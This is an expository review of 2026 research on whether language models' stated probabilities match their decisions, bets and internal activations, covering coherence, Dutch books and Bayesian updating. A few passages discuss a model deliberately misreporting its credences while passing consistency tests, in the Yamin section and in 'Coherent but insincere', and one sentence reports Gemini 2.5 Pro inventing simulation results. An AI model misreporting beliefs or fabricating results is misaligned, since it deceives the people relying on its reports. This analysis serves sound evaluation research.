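In a game, a model can state a belief and act in the same reply, so the belief has no time to change in between. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) had models play a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins immediately. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

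Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and was right once. Other models did better, though on very few captures: GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (or 4 of 10 when it could write longer replies), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

These figures show severe overconfidence, at least in Flash-Lite, but not that the model acted against its beliefs. A player who sincerely thought a piece was probably royal would capture it. The selection of cases also makes the beliefs look worse, since a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting.

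Most of the captures are hard to treat as bets, because chess players also take pieces to gain material. Joshi looked at 91 captures by Flash-Lite on turns when it had named at least two possible royal pieces. In 24 of them (26%), it took a piece it had named, compared with 29% expected by chance. In one game it put 70% and 20% on two pieces, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons and won because the third happened to be royal. A sharper test would count how often the model captured a piece it had called probably royal when it had the chance, since declining would usually mean giving up a likely win.

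Letting a model reason before it acts may bring its actions closer to its beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate what gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, believed about its position in a simple maze. They inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it made, then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though its beliefs about its position, as estimated by the probes, were less precise after reasoning.

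Those beliefs came from probes, which may miss part of what guides a model's moves. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the gap between beliefs and moves in strategic games also appears when the model states its beliefs in words, so faulty probes can't fully explain it.

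## Do models make decisions as if they believed their stated probabilities?

To infer a model's credence from a bet, researchers must assume that the model wants to win and must guess how much risk it will accept. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) introduces two tests that avoid these assumptions. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one chat and a decision in another, then check whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its goals, could believe the stated probabilities and make those decisions.

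Their definition of "roughly rational" is generous. Suppose the question is whether a patient is ill, and the agent's credence is p. Let u(a, ill) and u(a, well) be the value the agent places on action a in each case, and λ_a the probability that it takes that action. The agent chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σ λ_a [p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)] − C(λ)

The first part is ordinary expected value. C is a penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions or stay close to a habit, so the definition covers agents that hesitate or make mistakes. The values can be anything, as long as they depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill.

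### Decisions that reveal more than the number

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In separate chats, the model diagnoses the disease in 100 of these patients and rules it out in the other 100. If 45 patients in the first group have the disease and only 15 in the second, the model's diagnoses reflect some information about who has the disease that its stated probabilities leave out.

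In an agent that reports its credence truthfully, this can't happen. The details of a case affect its decision only through its credence, so among patients with the same credence, any remaining differences in its decisions are unrelated to who is ill. Formally,

P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p)

One can measure how badly a model fails this test by predicting who is ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together, and comparing the errors. In the example, adding the decision reduces the average squared error by 11%, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

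A model could pass the first test by stating random numbers and making random decisions, since neither would contain any information about the patient. The second test therefore requires decisions to shift steadily as the stated probability rises. If the only options are to diagnose the disease or rule it out, the share of diagnoses should never fall. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates this because deferrals might become more common at first and then rarer.

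Yamin and colleagues handle this by giving each action a score d_a, which measures how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With q_a(p) as the share of cases at stated probability p in which the model takes action a, the average score should not fall when the stated probability rises from p to p′:

Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

For example, suppose diagnosing the disease scores 1, deferring scores 0.5 and ruling it out scores 0. If the model rules out the disease for 80% of low-risk patients and defers on the rest, the average score is 0.10. If it rules out the disease for 50% of medium-risk patients, defers on 40% and diagnoses 10%, the average rises to 0.30. The researchers don't know a model's real values, so they search for the scores that make the smallest rise between neighbouring risk groups as large as possible. A model fails only if no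 set of scores makes the average rise from each group to the next.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves, on the cases tested, exactly like some roughly rational agent who holds the stated probabilities. But the model need not hold those probabilities itself, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. Even a model that simply halved every credence before stating it could pass, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information.

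### Results in four medical settings

Each language model received 200 cases in each of four settings and answered every question five times. Two settings used real data, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used statistical models of feverish and crying children that a paediatric expert had built. The language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

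| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | 95% interval | Smallest rise (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

A separate statistical test found that decisions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and setting. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove it. On the second test, the average score clearly rose at every step in nine combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no rise at some step. Only Llama in the fever setting clearly failed, and by a small margin (−0.011).

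Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, though that depends on the comparison. In the example of 200 patients, all of whom the model gave a 30% chance of being ill, an error reduction of 5% would mean that 40% of the patients it diagnosed were ill, compared with 20% of those it cleared. A doctor would want to know about that difference. The averages also hide variation between settings. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reduction was 9.9% for heart disease and 0.9% for diabetes.

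Some of the low figures may come from decisions that hardly varied. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four settings and models and found that in some conditions the models almost always deferred. If a model always defers, its decisions carry no information, so it passes the first test whatever probabilities it states.

A model that believes its stated probabilities can also fail the test. For example, it might be readier to diagnose heart disease in frail patients because it considers a missed case worse for them. If frail patients were also ill more often than their stated probabilities suggested, the model's decisions would carry extra information about who was ill, even though the cause was its values. The definition rules out values that vary between patients in this way, because allowing them to vary enough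 could justify any behaviour.

The model may also have reached different conclusions in the two chats. If its reasoning led to 25% when it stated a probability and 40% when it made a diagnosis, the diagnosis would contain information missing from the stated probability, but the model wouldn't have withheld anything.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for this kind of variation by treating a stated probability as one noisy measurement of a hidden credence. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

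For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range that contained the probability. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. All of them told the model to reason before answering.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for each case. The chance that the language model says yes to decision j is

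logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The two constants are the same for every case. The language model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j, which gives its threshold for that decision. The slope β_j, which must be positive, measures how sharply it switches. With a threshold of 10% and a slope of 1, a model with a hidden credence of 20% would recommend screening 69% of the time. With a slope of 4, it would do so 96% of the time.

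The model's stated probabilities vary around a hidden number, z, and their average equals z, so z is on the same scale as the stated probabilities.

To test the fit, Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, when a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions ranked those cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95). The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves barely improved the predictions.

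A single stated probability contained most of this information. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. If the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for instance, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. Asking fifteen more questions therefore does little to improve predictions of what a strong model will decide.

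But concordance measures only whether the stated probabilities rank the cases in the right order. Suppose the instructions say to screen patients with at least a 20% risk, but the model screens only those whose stated risk is above 40%. Its stated probabilities would predict its decisions perfectly, even though it would wrongly turn away every patient between 20% and 40%. We therefore have to check the threshold at which a model acts to find out whether it treats its stated 30% as a 30% chance.

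### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt gave a probability threshold for screening, another said how much worse it was to miss a case than to screen a healthy patient, and the third offered a bet. Someone with credence z who can win r points or lose one should accept the bet if

z × r > (1 − z) × 1, or z > 1 / (r + 1)

The same formula applies if a missed case costs r times as much as an unnecessary screening.

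| Instructed threshold | Cost of a missed case | Winnings for each point at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times a false alarm | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 |

An agent that follows the instructions and cares only about the average result should treat all three versions alike. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to this. Because z is on the same scale as the model's stated probabilities, this is fairly direct evidence that the model acts on a stated 20% as a 20% chance, at least in these domains.

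Qwen3 32B and especially the small Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds depended on the form of the question. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this reasonable. But it can't explain why a model departs from a plain instruction to screen at 10%, since that prompt mentions no payoffs. In those cases, the model either failed to follow the instruction or used a different probability from the one it stated.

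The weaker models' decisions still generally became more likely as the hidden number rose. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. On this view, if Gemma gives one event 20% and another 10%, it considers the first more likely, but the numbers themselves shouldn't be used to predict what it will do.

The explicit thresholds also make the task easier. A model told to screen at 10% can estimate the risk in its reasoning and compare it with 10%, so the result partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Each domain has one decision without a stated threshold, which better shows how a model behaves when nobody has told it to use a probability. On those decisions, the strong models still acted almost as if they had a cutoff, switching from no to yes over a narrow range of z.

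### Different reasoning, different beliefs

A model's credence can depend on the reasoning it happens to produce. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five new chats and asked for a probability.

About half the variation in the probabilities given for a single case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning, and the rest from differences between answers that followed the same reasoning. So if one line of reasoning leads to 15% and another to 30%, a model told to act at 20% or above may state a probability below the threshold in one chat and act in another, even if both responses are sincere.

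In a second experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped predict one another, so chats with the same model seem to start from similar beliefs and then diverge.

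This probably explains some of the extra information that Yamin and colleagues found in models' decisions. When Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the same test with their hidden number instead of a single stated probability, the extra information was small for capable models, under 5% in relative terms. Their test is easier to pass because they inferred the hidden number from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

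The branching method also solves a problem that affects most comparisons of models' stated probabilities with their decisions. Asking for both in the same chat lets the model base its decision on the number it stated, but in separate chats its reasoning can differ. The method copies the same reasoning into two chats, then asks for the probability in one and the decision in the other. This avoids both problems as long as the reasoning contains no number.

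### Adopting someone else's costs

A stated probability is only half of what a user needs to predict a decision. The other half is how the model weighs the possible mistakes. In their paper on revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues take the stated probability as the model's belief and work out which costs would best explain its diagnoses. With credence p, the expected cost of each action is

- diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) × c_FP
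- ruling it out: p × c_FN
- deferring: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed case. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and deferring 0.3, the best policy is to rule out the illness below 7.5%, diagnose it above 70% and defer in between.

They then counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs. They tried the model's own stated costs, costs fitted to its decisions, and costs fitted to the decisions it made when the prompt included its earlier probability.

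| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The penalties the models said they assigned to different outcomes predicted their decisions poorly, and usually exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted penalties, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. A high score can also be trivial, because a model that always deferred would score 100% if the penalty for deferring were low enough.

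The last column is hard to interpret because including a probability in the prompt changed how the models made decisions. They became more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had increased. Supplying the true probability did not improve their decisions in the way one would expect if they had simply corrected their beliefs and kept the same penalties. Cases with larger predicted gains tended to show slightly smaller actual gains (a correlation of −0.26). Perfect agreement with a probability in the prompt therefore doesn't show that the model was using that probability before it was supplied.

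The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often by too little or too much, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the instructed costs.

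*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results as models tending to revert to their own preferences. That seems too strong, and "imprecise" would describe most of the results better. A model that adjusts less than the user asked may be partly keeping its own preferences, but one that adjusts more than the user asked has moved too far from them.

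### Decisions with known payoffs

When payoffs are simple, models' decisions can fit their stated probabilities even if those probabilities are badly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it gained $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

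All the models remained overconfident. Given their estimates, they decided roughly as an agent maximising expected utility would, so their losses came mainly from the estimates. Several models became much more selective after failing a few contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell to around 50%, while its average stated chance of success fell much less.

Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the model had lost confidence in its abilities but hadn't lowered its stated estimates to match, in which case its decisions reflected its credence better than its stated estimates did. These explanations are hard to separate when all the contracts pay the same amount. Varying the payoffs would help, just as bets at several prices can distinguish a cautious bettor from a doubtful one.

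Sun and colleagues removed more of the uncertainty by using invented data for which they knew the right probability. Each prompt listed past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new one. The model gave a probability in one chat, and in others decided whether to label the case positive under nine different sets of costs. This allowed them to split the cost of bad decisions, beyond what the best decisions would have cost, into two parts:

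total loss = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability

On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost little from either wrong probabilities or failing to act on its probabilities. With five features, its total loss was 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and 0.017 of that came from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, the loss from wrong probabilities was similar (0.015), but the loss from not acting on them rose from 0.005 to 0.019.

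Like a price list, the nine decisions also reveal a probability, as long as the model switches only once as the penalty for false alarms rises. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always switched at most once. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% to 71%. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its apparent inconsistency came from difficulty working out which action matched the probability. By contrast, with three features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing from mismatched decisions even without reasoning.

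Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on hail forecasts. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities cut the loss from wrong probabilities by 0.125. The model's total loss fell by only 0.024 when it made its decisions in separate chats, but by 0.111 when its stated probability was still in the conversation. Training that rewarded good decisions cut the total loss in separate chats by 0.184, but cut the loss from wrong probabilities by only 0.020. In this model, training could change either the stated probability or the decisions without much changing the other, which would be surprising if both depended on a single credence.

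### Why did the earlier models bet so badly?

These results are much better than those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against the side their measured beliefs favoured. This is probably partly because models have improved. In Smolin and Wilder's study, more capable models are more consistent, and the older and smaller models have similar trouble with bets.

But Pal and colleagues' sample included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made no mistakes on the coin tosses, so weak models can't be the whole explanation. Smolin and Wilder also described their bets only by their payoffs, without a market price that might change the model's belief.

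The measures differ too. A model scores higher on concordance if it accepts more bets on likelier events, even if its threshold is wrong, so concordance is an easier test than counting bets on the right side of a price. Smolin and Wilder's models also reasoned before every answer, while Pal and colleagues' models had to reply with one letter and couldn't reason first. Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 suggest that reasoning alone can matter a good deal.

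The two studies have no models in common, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the design. Testing GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts would largely separate the two effects.

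## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Researchers can also test whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 55% chance of no rain, at least one of the numbers is wrong whether or not it rains, because they should add up to 100%.

### The rules and the sure loss

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. A conjunction can't be likelier than either of its parts, so "rain and wind" can't be likelier than "rain". New evidence should change a probability according to Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

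P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of diabetes, and a test comes back positive for 80% of people with diabetes and 20% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes after a positive result should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Anyone who accepts the 10%, 80% and 20% should also accept the 31%, whether or not the 10% was right.

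Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected these rules to betting. Suppose a bettor uses the model's stated probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay a dollar, and will buy or sell at those prices. The bettor will pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 55 cents for one on a dry day, or $1.15 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 15 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities summed to 90% instead, an opponent could buy both tickets from the bettor for 90 cents and collect a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

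A Dutch book measures how inconsistent the stated probabilities are, but it doesn't mean that anyone could take the model's money. A model that paid ten cents less than its stated price for each ticket would spend only 95 cents on the pair and couldn't lose.

### Errors like those people make

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England and half concerned politics and society. The models had to reply with just a number. For each pair, the researchers asked separately about A, B, both, either, and each one without the other, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

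P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

Sums with as many added probabilities as subtracted ones averaged close to zero, but sums with more added than subtracted came out too high, as they do for people. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that a model's underlying probabilities are coherent but its reports are pulled towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model always reports a credence c as 0.8c + 0.1. It would report credences of 30% in A, 20% in B without A, and 50% in A or B as 34%, 26% and 50%. The first two reports should add up to the third, but they add up to 60%. Its reports for a claim and its negation would still add up to 100%, because the two errors cancel. A model can therefore pass this simplest test of coherence while distorting nearly every number it states.

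### One conversation or several

More recent models do much better when they see all the related questions together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets contained a claim and its negation, ten contained the same question with a series of thresholds, and ten contained two wordings of one question.

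When each question had its own chat, the model broke the rule in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 at 35%, and the chance that it wouldn't at 88%. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma in only one of the 30.

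The failure rates in separate chats exaggerate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, so answers of 50% and 51% to two wordings would count as much as 35% and 88%. Some of their pairs also aren't equivalent. One pair used the words "block" and "strike down" for what federal courts will do to restrictions on postal ballots. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's respective answers of 70% and 60% were reasonable.

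In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of the errors instead. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. In separate chats, they asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 events in all, and repeated this for 100 pairs of stock and date. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar of tickets traded.

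In the rain example, the bettor makes 15 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 7.5 cents per dollar. This is also the smallest correction that would restore coherence, since lowering both probabilities by 7.5 points gives 52.5% and 47.5%. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit per dollar always equals the smallest correction.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were therefore about 0.2 percentage points from coherent, on average. The other models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, so some of the hundredfold difference may reflect how much each one reasoned.

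Seemingly irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. One of the most damaging was a note saying that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". The note accompanied every question, so a model that moved each answer towards 70% would tend to give an event and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%. By contrast, asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero.

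Filbry and colleagues suggest that models lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next. But a model doesn't necessarily make up a new estimate each time it is asked the same question. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of repeated questions, so most of its incoherence came from stable differences between its answers to related questions.

Coherence also depends on which of a model's probabilities the researcher reads. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. The model's two stated probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.122 on average. For token probabilities, read from the first word of a yes-or-no reply, the average error was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs they favoured "no" for both questions.

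### Learning from new evidence

Pal and colleagues, who ran the betting experiments, also tested how models update their probabilities. In an experiment on diabetes, they compared a model's prior (its probability before seeing further evidence) with the posterior it stated afterwards. The posterior was usually a worse predictor than the prior.

An agent that understands its evidence should expect that evidence to improve its predictions. Suppose its prior is 30%, and a test has a 25% chance of raising this to 60% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 20%. Taking the test improves its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18. The models in the diabetes experiment must have misjudged the evidence, overreacted to it or combined it badly with what they already believed. But their worse predictions don't prove that they broke Bayes' rule, because an agent that follows the rule can also do worse if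 it is wrong about what a test result means.

To detect a breach of Bayes' rule, researchers have to compare the model's stated posterior with the one implied by its own prior and its own estimates of how likely the evidence was. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several ways of presenting evidence to a model. With some, the model's updates were nearly Bayesian. With others, the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

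This can happen when a model's other probabilities are wrong. In the earlier diabetes example, suppose a model believes that only 5% of healthy people test positive, when the true figure is 20%. Bayes' rule would raise its probability of diabetes from 10% to 64%, although the correct posterior is 31%. A rule of thumb that raised it to 35% would be incoherent but much more accurate. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is mistaken. A gap between the stated posterior and the calculated one therefore doesn't show that the stated posterior is the less accurate of the two.

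Filbry and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by supplying every probability the models needed. In their invented world of proteins, a model had to identify a protein from up to six measurements. Without reasoning, each of the five models gave the right protein a final probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian who also chose the measurements. In one case, Gemma 4 31B gave two candidates 64% and 36% without reasoning, and the correct 97% and 3% with reasoning.

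A harder version had no exact solution and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but it could not run code, so it made up the simulation's results and gave 85% for one protein instead of 26%. When the researchers let it run code, it answered 27%. The failures without reasoning or code were therefore mostly failures of calculation, and they are weak evidence about whether such models have stable beliefs when nobody supplies the probabilities.

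Larger models also tend to do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and how closely its updates tracked those required by Bayes' rule. The measure of tracking is itself a correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. Using the same kind of measure, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that updating in long games got worse from round to round. In the early rounds, beliefs read from the model's internal activations followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs it stated.

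### Must next-word predictors be exploitable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that no amount of progress can fully remove these faults. He argues that when a model states a probability, it is predicting which probability claim is likely to come next in the text, which is a different task from estimating how likely the event is. He concludes that answers produced this way are bound to be open to a Dutch book.

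He assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities reflect the meaning of the text, so that "yes" to a question is as likely as "no" to its negation. Even so, the model's answers can be inconsistent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% for A, 40% for B and 80% for "A or B". These token probabilities are coherent. But if the software always picks the most likely word, the model will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B".

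Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain about claims of likelihood. In a hypothetical case, it might be equally likely to write "60%" or "50%" for an event, and "40%" or "50%" for its negation. If it answers the two questions in separate chats, the numbers will fail to add up to 100% half the time.

The newer results fit part of this argument. Most of the incoherence appears across separate chats, and Goldstein accepts that a model might avoid the problem within one continuous conversation. He suggests that any agent in that case would belong to the conversation and stop existing when it ended.

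But the architecture doesn't determine how serious the problem is. All 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested generate text by predicting tokens, yet the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. Random sampling also explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because its answers rarely changed. A model that works out a number before writing it can put nearly all its token probability on that number, which undermines the assumption that it will be uncertain about likelihood claims. Li and colleagues mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for claims and their negations summed to almost exactly 1.

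An agent that could lose at most a fifth of a cent per dollar on a set of bets seems coherent enough for most purposes, though Goldstein may be right that perfect coherence across every possible chat is impossible.

### Which number is wrong?

If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 55% chance of a dry day, the two numbers can't both be faithful reports of a single, stable probability. The model may have credences of 60% and 40% and overstate the second, or credences of 45% and 55% and overstate the first. It may also have reasoned differently in two chats, reached different beliefs, and reported each faithfully. The numbers add up to 115% in every case, so the sum alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

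Incoherent probabilities can still be informative. The Brier scores of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Even Mistral Small's answers carried some information, although much of it may have been only that a return is more likely to fall in one of three ranges than in the fourth. But more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

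Incoherence can also help identify which answers to distrust. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which says that the chance of rain must equal the average of its chances under each possible weather pattern, weighted by how likely each pattern is. Incoherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. When it persisted on a question, the model's answer was more likely to be wrong.

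Correcting incoherent probabilities always helps a little. If a model gives 60% for rain and 55% for no rain, changing these to 52.5% and 47.5% lowers the combined squared error by about 0.011 whether or not it rains. But the corrected numbers are a compromise between the model's two answers, and may not match anything it believes.

### Coherent but insincere

A model that adjusts its answers away from its credences can still be coherent. Suppose its credence that a drug will cause a serious side effect is 5%, but it reports 20%. It can report 80% for the negation, give no conjunction a higher probability than either of its parts, and update the 20% by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. No bettor could build a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss) against these answers, because a forecaster who believed 20% would give the same ones. The adjustment would break the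 rules of probability only if it varied with the wording or form of the question.

Coherence between answers within one chat is especially weak evidence of sincerity because the model can calculate its second answer from its first, as it can with bets. It is harder for the model to make its answers agree across separate chats by arithmetic alone, but training could still have taught it to exaggerate consistently in all of them.

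## What inside the model produces the stated number?

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can trace the computation that leads to the stated number, whereas tests of coherence only compare the model's answers with one another. Four studies from 2026 suggest that the number draws on a signal that also affects whether the model keeps its answer. But this signal only weakly predicts whether the answer is right, and in some small models particular components raise the number.

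### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. A mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never backward. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

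A probe estimates some quantity from a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum. A researcher might record the activations after a thousand answers, mark which answers were right, and find the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness. The model may not use that information, just as a hospital's records may be enough to predict which patients will miss appointments even if nobody there has tried to predict it.

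To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In activation steering, they average the activations from high-confidence cases, subtract the average from low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference v to the activations h:

h_new = h + αv

If the vector v captures confidence, adding αv to the model's activations should raise the stated number when α is positive and lower it when α is negative. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. If activations from a run that ended in "almost certain" raise the rating in a run that would have ended in "unlikely", those activations must carry something that affects the rating.

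### Computed on request or stored in advance

Suppose a model correctly answers that a hare's nest is called a form, and a user then asks how confident it is. The model might evaluate its answer only when asked, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two hypotheses in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, and a set of trivia questions.

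The prompt contained the question, the model's answer and a line break. It then asked for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which the model had to give its rating without reasoning first. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the request for a rating cannot change the activations at the line break. If those activations contain a signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed it before reaching the request.

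Steering at the line break changed the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the signal forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers built the steering direction from 50 correct answers, 25 rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", so it wasn't simply a direction for correct answers.

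They then hid the answer from the model by replacing the initial activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The confidence ratings dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer partly reversed the drop.

The activations at the line break might have encoded only the answer, which the model could use to compute a rating later. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues copied these activations between questions. When a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying in the opposite direction raised the rating. Both changes were larger than the disruption caused by swapping activations between questions with similar confidence.

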